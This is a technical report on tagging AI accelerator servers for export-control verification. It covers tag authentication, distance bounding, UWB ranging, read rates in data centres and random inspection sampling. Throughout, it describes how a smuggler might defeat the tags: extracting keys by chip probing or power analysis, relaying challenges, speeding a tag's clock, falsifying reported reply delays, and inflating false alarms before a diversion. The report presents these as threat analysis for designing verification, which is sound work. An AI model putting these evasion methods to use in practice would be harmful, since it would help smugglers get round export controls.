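There are about 4.4 trillion possible challenges. An attacker who had secretly recorded the tag's answers to a million of them would have the answer to the next challenge only about once in 4.4 million attempts.

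If the tag and the checker use the same key, anyone who can check answers can also forge them. Storing the keys in readers that the holder might open would therefore be risky. Impinj's central service avoids this risk, but an export-control agency would have to rely on a private company for every check. An inspector without a network connection could save the exchanges and submit them later.

With public-key cryptography, a reader can check a tag without holding a secret, so a thief who opened the reader would find nothing that let him forge the tag's answers. The chip in NXP's *NTAG X DNA* generates its own private key, and a certificate authenticates the matching public key. However, this is a near-field chip that works over centimetres, so an inspector would have to go to each server.

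Some tags can also check the reader. The ICODE DNA, for example, supports mutual authentication, in which the tag and the reader each prove that they hold a key. This can stop strangers from querying the tags with their own readers. Data-centre operators might want this protection if they consider their number of servers confidential.

### Stored keys and keys derived from the chip

UHF authentication chips from Impinj and NXP store their keys internally. A well-equipped laboratory may be able to recover a key by opening the chip and probing its memory, or by measuring small changes in the chip's power consumption as it computes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test equipment maker Keysight raises the possibility that someone could use a focused ion beam, which can cut into chips, to extract a processor's secrets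 and then impersonate it.

The alternative is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the key from manufacturing variation. Many memory cells, for instance, tend to start up as the same 0 or 1 every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Each time the tag receives power, it reads this pattern and turns it into the key. Some cells' startup values change with temperature and age, so the chip also needs stored correction data.

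A derived key is not in memory when the power is off, so an attacker can't find it there with a microscope. But the key exists while the tag is computing, so an attacker may still be able to recover it by measuring the tag's power consumption. Correcting errors in the pattern the key is derived from also takes energy, and a passive tag has little. After years beside a hot accelerator, the pattern might change too much to correct, and a genuine tag would fail the check.

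For tagging accelerators, it matters more that each tag has its own key. If extracting a key cost $50,000, say, a smuggler might do it for a server worth $280,000, but he would have to repeat the work for every server. If all the tags at a site shared a key, he would only have to do it once. Tamper-evident packaging around the tag's chip would also help, because he would have to damage the packaging to get at the key.

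With either kind of key, the verifier must trust the factory that loads the stored keys or records the derived ones. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that embedding location tracking by using secure rooms at a subcontractor for final programming and testing would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon decided against it and relies on a key that it inserts at its own factory. An extra $3 would hardly matter for a tag on a server, although it would for most goods that carry tags.

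### What authentication costs in range

A passive tag powers its cryptography from the reader's signal, so it needs a stronger signal to authenticate itself than to send its number. The table uses the earlier free-space example, with a reader radiating 4 W at 915 MHz, and assumes the makers' sensitivity figures already include the tag's antenna.

| Chip | Power needed to read | Power needed to authenticate | Calculated reading range | Calculated authentication range |
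|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impinj M850 | −25.5 dBm | No cryptographic authentication | 31 m | None |
| Impinj M775 | −24 dBm | −22.5 dBm | 26 m | 22 m |
| NXP UCODE DNA | −19 dBm | −18 dBm | 15 m | 13 m |

Authentication shortens the M775's range by about 16%, and the figures in NXP's *UCODE® DNA* imply a loss of about 11% for that chip. Metal would reduce all of these distances but should leave the percentages much the same. Cryptography explains little of the UCODE DNA's shorter range, since the chip also needs more power for an ordinary reading. A buyer who wants authentication also has fewer chips to choose from, and choosing the M775 over the M850 means authenticating at 22 m instead of reading at 31 m.

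Authentication shortens a tag's range, but so little that range is a poor reason to do without it. An NXP manager quoted in Identity Week's *NXP unveils UCODE DNA* exaggerated in promising that the chip would make "decisions on security versus read range a thing of the past", but NXP does claim a range of up to 15 m for it. According to RAIN Alliance's *NXP Completes Field Trial with Over 100 Military Vehicles*, the tags worked at up to 12 m on vehicles moving at up to 150 km/h. A vehicle at that speed crosses the 24 m within the reader's range in less than 0.6 seconds, so the authentication exchange must be fairly quick. These are the vendor's own claims, and vehicles are a different setting from racks of servers.

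A tag near the edge of a reader's range may have enough power to send its identifier but not to authenticate itself. In the example, this would happen to an M775 between 22 and 26 m away. An inspector should move closer and try again before treating a failed authentication as a sign of forgery.

Tags with batteries can use stronger cryptography, including public-key methods, without losing range. At one message an hour, authentication would shorten the life of the coin-cell tag described earlier by only about four months.

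### Why a correct answer doesn't show that the tag is near

A relay defeats challenge and response without breaking the cryptography. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, explain that the attacker's devices only forward the challenge and the answer, so they don't need the key that the tag uses to compute the answer. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) lists contactless payments, wireless car keys and access cards among the systems at risk.

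A holder who can easily peel a tag off its server has no reason to use a relay. Relays become attractive once the tag is bound so strongly that it must travel with the server, so stronger binding makes it more important for a verifier to know how far away the tag is.

A short reading range doesn't prevent relaying, since the tag only has to be close to the attacker's device. But because no signal travels faster than light, the time an answer takes sets a limit on the tag's distance:

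*d* ≤ *c* × (*m* − *p*) / 2

Here *d* is the distance to the tag, *c* is the speed of light (about 30 cm per nanosecond), *m* is the measured round-trip time, and *p* is the time the tag takes to process the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. An error of one nanosecond therefore changes the calculated distance by 15 cm. If the processing time is uncertain by one microsecond, the distance is uncertain by 150 m.

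The limit is safe only if the verifier subtracts the shortest time in which anyone could produce the answer. Suppose the verifier accepts tags up to 10 m away and allows 100 nanoseconds for processing. The signal's round trip takes about 67 nanoseconds, so the deadline is about 167 nanoseconds. A device that could answer instantly would meet this deadline from 25 m away.

Ordinary tags are far too slow for distance bounding. Hancke and Kuhn note that a tag may take several milliseconds to compute a cryptographic answer, while distance bounding can tolerate variations of only tens of nanoseconds. Many tags also take their clock signal from the reader, so an attacker could try to make a tag answer sooner by speeding up the clock. If a tag that normally takes 5 milliseconds answered in half that time, the attacker could use the time saved to hide an extra 375 km between the tag and the reader.

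The radio signal's bandwidth also limits how precisely distance can be measured. The resolution is roughly the speed of light divided by the bandwidth. Tags that follow ISO/IEC 14443 use about 300 kHz for data, so the resolution is about a kilometre even if the processing time is known exactly.

For export control, even a coarse limit could be useful. If a tag's answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the tag can't be more than 1,500 km away, however fast it computes. A reader in Singapore could then rule out a relay from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, but not one from Malaysia. The tag must answer in time, and the reader must record arrival times accurately. In most systems, the software receives a message only after error checking and retransmission have made its arrival time uncertain.

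### Distance bounding

In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed to solve this by keeping the slow computing out of the timed part of the exchange. In their protocol, the reader sends random bits one at a time, the tag immediately answers each with a random bit of its own, and the reader times each reply. Afterwards, the tag sends a cryptographic code or signature covering all the bits sent in both directions, which confirms that the genuine tag took part. An attacker could question the tag early by guessing the reader's bits, but the chance of guessing all *n* correctly is only 1 in 2ⁿ.

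Hancke and Kuhn adapted the idea for simple tags by moving the computing to the beginning:

1. The reader sends a random number, and both sides use it with the shared key to compute two lists of bits.
2. The reader starts timing and sends a single random bit, which tells the tag which list to use.
3. The tag immediately returns the next bit from that list and discards the corresponding bit from the other.
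4. They repeat the exchange many times, and the reader checks every answer and how long it took.

Looking up a bit takes only a few gate delays (the time a signal takes to pass through one of the chip's basic circuits). An attacker who queries the tag in advance guesses the right list half the time. When he guesses the wrong list, he still has a 1/2 chance of guessing the bit, so he succeeds in each round with probability 3/4. His chance of succeeding in all 64 rounds is about one in 100 million. Brands and Chaum's version needs only 27 rounds to make the attacker's chance this small, but the tag has to send an additional message at the end.

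Neither protocol protects the verifier if the genuine tag cooperates with a device closer to the reader. This is a serious limitation here because the holder is the likely cheat. If he extracts the tag's key, he can put a device containing the key beside the reader and pass the test while the tag is abroad. A distance check therefore depends on how well the tag protects its key.

Hancke and Kuhn proposed sending the timed bits as very short, wideband pulses while the tag still drew power from an ordinary 13.56 MHz reader. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) describes another design that might fit into passive or semi-passive tags. Both are research designs, and the Impinj and NXP product descriptions for the UHF chips in the table do not list distance bounding. Using sound instead of radio would make timing easier, since sound is about a million times slower, but an attacker could then relay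 the exchange by radio and make the tag seem closer than it is.

### Ultra-wideband tags

Ultra-wideband (UWB) radios send pulses lasting about a nanosecond, over a bandwidth of at least 500 MHz. The bandwidth formula gives a resolution of about 60 cm, and receivers improve on this by analysing the shape of the signal. According to *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), two common UWB radios record arrival times in steps of about 16 trillionths of a second, equivalent to 4.7 mm of distance, but reflections and other errors limit the accuracy of distance measurements to about 10 cm.

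The IEEE 802.15.4z standard adds a secret sequence of pulses to the message. The two devices generate it from a shared key, so an attacker can't predict the pulses and send them early to make a tag seem closer. The devices exchange several messages to correct for clock errors. Without this correction, a clock error of 20 parts per million over a one-millisecond reply delay would shift the measured distance by 3 m.

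In *Smartphones with UWB*, Heinrich, Krollmann and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately phones from Apple, Samsung and Google and a development board from the chipmaker Qorvo measure distance. They tested each device on a rotating platform outdoors, in a laboratory and in a parking garage. The average error was below 20 cm in every series of measurements, but only 20% to 60% of readings were within the 10 cm that chipmakers advertise. Some readings were too short, by up to 5 m on the Samsung phone and 3 m on the others. The maximum outdoor distance ranged from 11.6 m for the Google phone to 40 m for the iPhone, whose software appeared to impose the limit.

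Errors of this size would not change which country a server appears to be in, though an inspector might look for it in the wrong rack. Missing readings would be more of a problem. Outdoors at 5 m, the Google phone failed to measure properly in 37.8% of positions, mostly when its antenna pointed away from the other phone. A tag between metal servers might fail more often. An inspector should take several readings from different positions and not rely on one unusually short distance.

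Researchers have made devices using the standard's common high-rate mode appear several metres closer than they were, though fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. In *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB*, Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues (2023) argue that this mode can be secure only if the receiver is adequately designed, and they offer a security proof for one such design. The standard also has a low-rate mode with more widely spaced pulses, which allows simpler security schemes. Phones don't support it, but that needn't matter to a verifier who supplies both the tags and the readers.

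A holder who alters a tag's software can make the tag seem closer than it is. In ordinary UWB ranging, each device reports how long it waited before replying, and the distance calculation subtracts that time. In a simple two-message exchange, a tag that overstated its wait by one microsecond would seem 150 m closer. The secret pulses protect against outsiders but don't prevent this. The verifier therefore needs tags that resist alteration, or a protocol like Hancke and Kuhn's in which the tag has almost no waiting time to misreport.

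UWB also needs a battery. Heinrich and colleagues write that coin-sized consumer trackers last several months on a charge, which is too short for an installed server. A tag for accelerators could measure its distance much less often. If each measurement drew 100 milliamps for 20 milliseconds, once an hour, the coin cell discussed earlier would have enough charge for about seven years. That cell might not reliably supply such large bursts, so a bigger one would be safer.

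UWB is the better choice for now, but Wi-Fi may eventually offer an alternative that uses more familiar equipment. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) examined two recent additions to the Wi-Fi standard, one for secure distance measurement and one that increases bandwidth to approach UWB's accuracy. It found that security depended heavily on configuration and that few ordinary devices supported secure ranging.

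### Whose reader is it?

Knowing that a tag is 2 m from a reader is useful only if the verifier knows where the reader is. Hancke and Kuhn say their protocol can't convince anyone who doesn't trust the reader. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, describes a similar problem in Semiconductor Engineering. A chip that estimates its location from its distance to known internet servers can be deceived by fake servers inside a private data centre, unless it can authenticate the servers it contacts. Readers likewise need their own keys, so that the verifier can tell a real log from a forged one.

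A reader carried by the verifier's inspector gives the strongest evidence. The inspector can see which building he is in, and the chip holder cannot alter the reader while the inspector keeps it with him. But the reader provides evidence only during visits.

A sealed reader on the wall can check tags every hour and sign the results. The holder can reach the reader between inspections, so it needs the same protection as a tag, including a key that it erases if someone opens the case. The holder might also move the reader and all its tags together, which would leave the measured distances unchanged. A seal joining the reader to the building would reveal this at the next inspection. Checking these seals is quick because the 5,000 square metre hall described earlier might have as few as eight readers, compared with 1,250 servers at the example site.

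A holder who runs the reader controls its clock, stated location and log. The verifier can still generate the challenges itself and send them through the holder's reader. As long as the holder doesn't have the keys, a correct answer shows that a genuine tag responded after the verifier sent the challenge. The distance measurement is worthless because the holder can report any response time. If the verifier demanded and received correct answers from 50 randomly chosen tags within an hour, it would learn that the holder could still communicate with those tags, but not which country they were in.

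## Reading tags in a data centre and checking a sample

A genuine, well-attached tag doesn't help if the reader misses it. Data halls are difficult places to read tags because nearly everything in them is metal, and a tag that doesn't respond could mean a failed read or a missing server. This section uses the earlier example site, which has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. Every server has one passive UHF tag on the outside of its case.

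### From the loading bay to the regular round

The first step is to enrol each server's tag in the registry, along with the serial numbers of the server and its accelerators. Companies that track their own computer equipment already have routines for this. At the networking company Cisco, the make, model and destination of new equipment went automatically from the purchase order to the tracking system, according to RFID Journal's *Cisco’s Business-Driven RFID Strategy* (2012). Staff at a central receiving facility then attached a tag and linked it to the equipment's record.

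Tagging servers that are already in racks takes more organisation. The cable company Comcast had nearly 6,000 items to tag at one site. Its supplier assigned the tags in advance and stuck them on sheets of paper, one sheet per rack, so staff could go to a rack and attach all the tags on its sheet. RFID Journal's *Comcast Puts RFID in Data Centers to Track Assets* (2012) adds that a second engineer had to confirm each new entry. In an export-control scheme, the second person should work for the verifier, since two of the holder's employees could agree on a false entry.

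The inspector then does a baseline scan, trying to read every tag several times with the server lids closed and the racks full. Because the inspector has just seen all 1,250 servers, any tag that doesn't respond must be unreadable, and can be moved or replaced. In later scans, a tag that doesn't respond could also mean that the server has been removed.

After the baseline scan, the site can use gate readers at the doors to log tags on their way in or out. Cisco's system could alert a manager if equipment meant to stay in the building turned up at an exit. The site can also use fixed readers in the rows to check that servers are still in their racks. T-Systems and Intel tried both kinds of reader in Munich, with about 150 servers in eight racks, as RFID Journal's *T-Systems, Intel Test RFID to Track Servers at Model Data Center* (2012) describes. Each rack had an antenna and a door switch,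 and the reader took an inventory whenever the door opened or closed. This suits a verifier because the readings come just when someone could have removed a server.

The third kind is a reader that someone carries or pushes along the aisles. Comcast's staff used a cart with a reader and a laptop, plus a handheld antenna to confirm which rack a tag was in. In *Locating and tracking data center assets using active RFID tags and a mobile robot*, Nelson, Santala and colleagues at IBM (2013) used a robot instead of a person to carry a single reader around a working data centre. They did this to save money, because locating active tags precisely with fixed readers takes many readers, and each is expensive.

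If a tag doesn't respond, the inspector should scan again from another angle, then check the repair log, then look at the server, and open it only if doubts remain. The inspector should also start with the easiest check when an unexpected tag appears, which is whether it belongs to equipment next door.

### Measured read rates

The most useful published figure for passive tags on this kind of equipment comes from Cisco. Its director of operations said that staff with handheld readers found more than 98% of expected items on the first pass, compared with 45% before it introduced the tags. The time to audit a typical lab fell from more than a week to less than two hours. The 98% is the customer's own figure, and it isn't purely a read rate, because some items may have been missing from the room or recorded wrongly.

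In 2008, ODIN Technologies, which installs tag systems, tested seven types of tag designed for metal surfaces, partly in a data centre with more than 500 devices. RFID Journal (2008) reports that ODIN could take an inventory of a 40-server rack in under 30 seconds. The example site might have about 310 racks, since eight-accelerator servers are bulky and a rack may hold only four of them. At 30 seconds per rack, reading every rack would take about two and a half hours, plus walking time.

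ODIN's test results ranged from excellent to complete failure, depending on the tag and reader, according to RFID Journal's *RFID Benchmark Tests Prove Positive for IT Asset Tracking* (2008). ODIN's president rated data centres eight out of ten for difficulty, but said tags could work there 100% of the time. ODIN sells such systems, so the failures are probably more informative than the president's 100% claim.

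There seems to be no published read rate for active tags on servers. According to ServerWatch's *RF Code Tracks to the Rack*, the vendor RF Code said it had designed its system to track equipment down to the rack without human intervention, but that is a goal, not a test result. An export-control agency doesn't need to know exactly which rack a server is in, so the alarm rules should ignore errors of a rack or two.

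No university appears to have published a read-rate trial on servers in racks. Academic trials have used other goods, such as the clothing and footwear that the University of Arkansas RFID Research Center tested with passive UHF tags in a laboratory mock-up of a shop. For a rough comparison from logistics, a tag supplier announced that the retailer METRO had read 99% of pallet tags across 50,000 pallets at a German warehouse (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *METRO Group Completes RFID Deployment at Retailers Largest DC in Germany*, 2005). The calculations below also assume 99%, which is plausible for well-placed tags on servers but unproven.

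### Why readers miss tags

The metal around a tag often causes more trouble than the metal it is attached to. Tags made for metal surfaces are designed to work against a server's case, but ODIN found that neighbouring servers and the rack still interfered. When HP Labs tested tags on servers at the grocery chain Meijer, the metal rack acted as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves, so the team put the reader inside the rack (RFID Journal's *Meijer Tests HP’s IT Asset-Tracking RFID System*).

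A tag inside a server is even harder to read. ODIN attached small tags to memory modules and could read some of them with the lid off, but none with the metal case closed. Tags on the accelerator boards would probably be no easier to read, so the example has tags on the outside.

The angle also matters, because a simple antenna sends and receives almost nothing along its own length. In the memory-module test, sweeping the reader across the modules worked better than sweeping it parallel to them. *Reliability Techniques for RFID-Based Object Tracking Applications* (Rahmati, Zhong and colleagues, 2007) found that when tagged packages, pallets and people passed a reader, reliability depended on the tag's orientation, its distance from the antenna, its place on the object and the distance between tags.

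When many tags share a small space, their replies can collide. A UHF reader handles this by announcing a number of time slots, and each tag picks one at random. If there are as many slots as tags, about 37% of the slots contain exactly one reply, and the reader repeats the process for the remaining tags. Reading a rack of 40 tags takes roughly 110 slots, which is normally well under a second. Tags very close together can also block or detune each other, and repeating the scan doesn't fix this. Four large servers in a rack leave plenty of room between tags, but some newer AI systems use trays only about 4.4 cm high, so installers would have to stagger the tags.

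There seems to be no published trial of tags on liquid-cooled servers, although liquid cooling is now common for the most powerful accelerators. Its effect on tag signals probably depends on where the liquid is. Water and antifreeze weaken UHF signals, but in most designs the coolant runs through hoses and metal plates inside the case, so a tag on the front should be largely unaffected, though a tag beside the hoses at the back might be harder to read.

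Immersion cooling, in which the whole server sits in a tank of non-conducting fluid, is less predictable. A fluid with twice the permittivity of air would lower the resonant frequency of a fully immersed antenna by about 30%, so an antenna made for 915 MHz would work best near 650 MHz, well outside the reader's band. The installer could use a tag designed for the fluid or mount an ordinary tag above the surface, but the metal tank might still block the signal. A baseline scan would show whether either solution worked.

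A second tag on each server is a cheap remedy for many of these problems. Rahmati and colleagues found that simple redundancy improved reliability significantly, and *The Practicality of Multi-Tag RFID Systems* found in experiments that putting several tags on an object made it more likely to be detected. The tags should face different directions or be on different sides of the case, because two tags behind the same steel panel will fail together. A second tag also helps to explain a missing reading. If only one tag responds, the server is probably there and the other tag has failed or been removed.

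### Missed tags and stray readings

At a 99% read rate, each pass misses about 12 of the 1,250 tags. If the misses are independent, each missed tag has a 1% chance of being missed again on a second pass. Two passes therefore leave an average of 0.125 tags unread, or one tag in every eight two-pass scans of the site.

Suppose instead that ten tags are behind cable trays and never respond, while the reader detects the other 1,240 tags 99.8% of the time. The first pass again misses about 12 tags, so the overall read rate looks the same, but the second pass still misses the ten blocked tags. A verifier can tell the two situations apart by comparing the lists of missing tags from each pass. If the same ten are on both lists, either something is blocking them or the servers are gone, and only a visit will show which. The baseline scan should have identified the blocked ones already.

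If the site scans once a day and every missed reading triggers an alarm, independent misses alone would cause about 4,600 false alarms a year. Raising an alarm only after a tag is missed two days in a row reduces this to about 46 a year, and requiring three days reduces it to about one every two years. A three-day wait should be acceptable for installed accelerators.

Readers can also detect tags outside the area being checked. The problem is worst with active tags, because some systems report only that a tag is within range, typically 300 feet (90 m) or more, according to RFID Journal's *How Accurate Are RFID Systems?*. Radio waves pass through plasterboard and open doors, and metal surfaces can reflect them around corners, so a reader may log tags in the next room.

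Stray readings cause two kinds of false alarm. A gate reader may detect a server standing near the door and log it as leaving, or a row reader may detect a neighbouring company's tags and report unregistered equipment. Stray readings can also hide a real problem. If the holder moves a licensed server into an unlicensed customer's room next door, the reader in the original hall may still log it as present.

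The verifier can prevent some stray readings by reducing the reader's power or putting shielding behind its antenna. *Decreasing false-positive RFID tag reads by improved portal antenna setups* (Keller, Thiesse and colleagues, 2012) covers another method, the arrangement of antennas at gates. The gate in Munich had an infrared motion detector, which helped the system register whether equipment was entering or leaving.

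Comparing readings from different readers is another good way to identify stray ones. If the gate logs a server as leaving but the row reader detects it in its rack a minute later, the gate reading was wrong. Suppose the gate falsely reports one departure a day and the row readers detect 99% of tags. Only about four of the 365 false reports a year will then coincide with a missed reading in the row. Those four will look like real departures, so somebody should check them in person.

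Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a country could deliberately increase the number of false alarms before moving illegal weapons. In a data hall, a holder could do this simply by rerouting cables so that they block 30 tags. After a month of visits that found nothing missing, inspectors might not hurry when five of those servers really disappear. The verifier should therefore investigate any rise in missed readings, even if each one has an innocent explanation, and require the holder to make blocked tags readable within a few days.

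### Opening servers at random

Even a perfect scan would detect only the tags. If someone has moved 12 tags intact to replica servers, as prosecutors allege happened with ordinary labels in the Super Micro case, all 1,250 tags will still respond. The inspector therefore has to open some of the servers and test what is inside.

Suppose the inspector chooses 300 servers at random, leaving 950 unopened. The first replica escapes with probability 950/1,250. If it does, 949 unopened places remain among the other 1,249 servers, so the second escapes with probability 949/1,249, and so on. The probability that the inspector misses all 12 is:

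(950/1,250) × (949/1,249) × … × (939/1,239) ≈ 0.037

The inspector therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one replica. The table gives the chance for other numbers of replicas and smaller samples.

| Replicas among 1,250 servers | Accelerators missing | 50 servers opened | 100 opened | 300 opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4% | 8% | 24% |
| 3 | 24 | 12% | 22% | 56% |
| 12 | 96 | 39% | 63% | 96% |
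| 125 | 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting large diversions but poor at detecting the loss of a server or two. A holder who wants to divert 96 accelerators is also less likely to be caught emptying 12 servers than taking one accelerator from each of 96. In the second case, an inspector who checked all eight accelerators in each of 300 sampled servers would almost certainly find at least one missing.

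These probabilities assume that a replica always fails the test. Reading the serial number on the case won't reveal a replica, but an empty case can't pass the cryptographic check that Avellar and Grunewald recommend running on the powered-up chip. If half the replicas passed a weaker test, the chance of catching at least one of the 12 would fall from 96% to 78%.

The verifier also has to choose the sample, and the holder must not learn the choice early enough to rearrange the servers. Fetter and Garwin suggest closing a site, or halting its activity, until the inspection is over. Shutting down a data centre would be expensive, but the inspector could ban moving hardware for the day and watch the doors.

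At half an hour per server, one person would need 150 hours, or nearly four weeks, to open 300 servers, and 25 hours to open 50. If the 12 replicas stayed in place, four visits with a new random sample of 50 each time would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. A single visit with a sample of 200 would have an 88% chance, but several visits give the verifier a chance of finding them sooner. Before opening anything, the inspector can also check whether the building has enough space and power for 1,250 such servers. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspection can expose a violation without exact records if the facility plainly couldn't house the chips it is supposed to have.

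A sample also reveals less if the tags can be copied. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, imagine a country with 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites. The country cheats by hiding 10% more tanks among them, painted with duplicate numbers. Each week, inspectors visit two sites and check a tenth of the tanks there. They can detect a duplicate only if they see both tanks with the same number. The chance of this is about 1.4% in any given week and rises to 50% over about a year.

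If each permitted tank has a tag that nobody can copy, any extra tank is by itself evidence of a violation. Checking 40 tanks at one site then has a 98% chance of finding at least one extra tank. This is a good reason to pay for accelerator tags that can prove they hold a secret key. If the tags had only fixed numbers and someone copied them, the verifier would have to notice the same number at two places, and the holder might claim that the server had moved between inspections.

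### Looking for one untagged accelerator

In their 1989 paper, Fetter and Garwin argue that tags can turn a limit on the number of weapons into a ban on untagged ones. They were writing about arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, where mobile weapons were hard to count. If inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December, they can't tell whether the country has 120 missiles or has moved the same 50 around. Counting the missiles at every site on the same day would solve this, but it would require many inspectors and reveal where every missile was.

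Their solution is to issue exactly one tag for each weapon the treaty permits and attach it to that weapon. A single missile without a valid tag is then evidence of a violation, wherever it is and however many others exist. In one of their examples, a country has hidden 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there. Four inspections a year give an 80% chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years, no matter how many missiles the treaty permits.

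A rule that every accelerator server in a licensed data hall must have a valid tag should work well. One untagged server would then be a violation, even if the inspector didn't know how many the company owned. A tag reader can't detect an untagged server, but a person can compare the number of servers in each rack with the number of tags that respond.

A design from the integrator of the Munich pilot could automate part of this comparison. It puts a small tag at each position in the rack, and a server placed there blocks that tag's signal. If the position tag can't be read and no server tag is detected there, the position may contain an untagged server. The pilot didn't use position tags, and a holder could interfere with them, so an inspector would still need to look at the racks.

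The rule also requires the tag to be on the right part. Fetter and Garwin point out that a permanent tag on a tank's fender would be useless, because someone could unbolt the fender and move it from tank to tank. They prefer the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove. A server's case is more like the fender, since the accelerators inside can be swapped. The chip package is the equivalent of the turret, but tags are hardest to read there.

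Finding an untagged accelerator outside a licensed hall proves nothing if companies may lawfully own one. Many untagged accelerators are already in use, so governments would have to require owners to register and tag them by some date, and define exactly which chips the rule covered. Fetter and Garwin had the same difficulty with soldiers, because an armed man without a tag might be a policeman. Tanks are easier to recognise, but a server containing controlled accelerators may look much like one containing unrestricted chips.

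Accelerators are also much easier to hide than missiles. Crews have to take missile launchers out for training, and satellites can sometimes photograph the launchers on the move. An accelerator card is used indoors, fits in a suitcase and can weigh little more than a kilogram. Inspectors might be able to search 1% of a missile deployment area, but no country is likely to let them search 1% of its commercial buildings for server rooms.

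Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags wouldn't find a hidden stockpile, but wrote that they would stop a cheat from mixing it with permitted weapons, so he would need secret facilities for storage, testing and repair. That would be expensive for missiles but would matter less for accelerators, which seldom need repair. At the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer, a hidden cluster of 1,000 accelerators would lose about five a year, and the owner could keep spares. In *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (2016), Glaser, DeLand and colleagues repeat the argument for a ban on untagged items but concede that there is "no silver bullet" for finding covert warheads.

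Even at a declared site, an inspector may never see the untagged item. Fetter and Garwin expected a cheating country to delay or refuse any inspection that would expose it. They also warned that the rest of the world might come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating, and dismiss the refusal. Export controls have an advantage because a licence can state in advance that refusing an inspection is a violation. The agency can then stop further sales to the company without proving where its chips went. Losing those sales matters to a data-centre operator that needs more chips, but not to a trading company that is about to close.

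The rule can still help at places that accelerators must pass through, such as ports and authorised repair centres. Fetter and Garwin suggested combining tag readers at such points with scales or X-ray machines, to flag any object that looks like a controlled weapon but has no valid tag for closer inspection. Customs officers could treat servers the same way. People who handle untagged equipment could also recognise it, and a technician or freight worker who reported one server could expose a much larger diversion.

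A smuggler who avoids those places can still hide a large amount of computing power by dividing it among several buildings. A group of 1,250 servers drawing about 10 kilowatts each needs more than 12 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. If the servers were spread across ten buildings, each building would need only about 1.3 megawatts, plus cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run from separate sites, so verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

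## Choosing tags for each stage and combining them with checks on the chip

No single class of tag works well in transit, in storage and in use. A shipment tracker can report from a lorry in an unexpected country but usually has no signal in a data hall. A passive tag can outlast its server but needs a reader nearby. The costs in this table are planning assumptions for an order of about a thousand tags, not supplier quotes.

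| Tag class | Range | Lifetime | What a reading shows | Tamper sensing | Likely failure | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, 13.56 MHz | Centimetres to 1 m | No battery to run out | The tag is next to the reader | A broken loop or antenna, found at the next reading | Nobody can reach the tag | $2 |
| Passive UHF | A few metres near metal, over 20 m in the open | No battery to run out | The tag is in the same part of the room | As above | Metal blocks the signal | $5 |
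| Battery-assisted UHF | Somewhat longer | 5 to 20 years | As for passive UHF, plus a log of openings | Continuous | Flat battery | $40 |
| Active | Tens of metres | 5 to 20 years | The tag is in or near the building | Continuous | Flat battery, or stray readings from next door | $40 |
| Ambient-powered | Targets of 10 to 50 m | No battery to run out | The tag is in or near the room | Only while it has energy | Nothing to harvest | Unknown |
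| Shipment tracker | Needs a phone or satellite signal, not a reader | Months at hourly reports | The tracker reported this position | Continuous, if fitted with sensors | No signal, or somebody removes it | $100 plus data |

How well each class suits a stage depends mostly on who can be there to read it.

| Tag class | Transit | Storage | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, 13.56 MHz | Checks at handover | Slow for large stocks | Confirming a single server |
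| Passive UHF | Checks at handover | Good for counting | Good for counting |
| Battery-assisted UHF | Records openings on the way | Best choice | Good for recording repairs |
| Active | Transmitter must be off in flight | Good if there is a receiver on site | Hard to tell one hall from the next |
| Ambient-powered | Unreliable in a dark crate | Unreliable in a dark crate | Possible once products exist |
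| Shipment tracker | Best choice | Battery may run out | Usually no signal |

### Why the best tag changes along the way

While servers are in transit, the verifier has no readers along the route and may not know the route. Only a tracker can report an unexpected destination, so it is worth using despite its short battery life. A passive tag on each server also helps, because port staff can read it when the servers change hands. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts with the export licence, but warn that people can forge documents. A customs officer's reading of the tag is harder for the holder to forge.

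Storage can last longer than the journey. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with its chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months after they reach a data centre. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

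Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Huang had earlier said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". But a count of deployed GPUs leaves out any still in boxes. A battery-assisted tag with a sensing loop suits boxed GPUs best, because an inspector can check the tag's log of box openings without unpacking anything.

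While servers are in use, a passive UHF tag on the outside of each one is enough for counting them, and the battery-assisted seal can stay on to record repairs. Neither has to report every hour, because a running chip can do that itself.

### The case against tags, and the reply

Writing for IAPS, Brass and Aarne objected that short-range tags need readers in every data centre, universal agreement and better authentication. Getting permission to install and inspect the readers is probably harder than paying for them. If a hall with 1,250 servers worth $280,000 each needed 20 readers at $5,000 each, installed and sealed, the readers would cost $100,000, or about 0.03% of the servers' value. A government can make permission a condition of an export licence, so that only companies that want licensed chips have to agree. But this puts no readers in places that never applied for a licence, which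 is where diverted chips end up.

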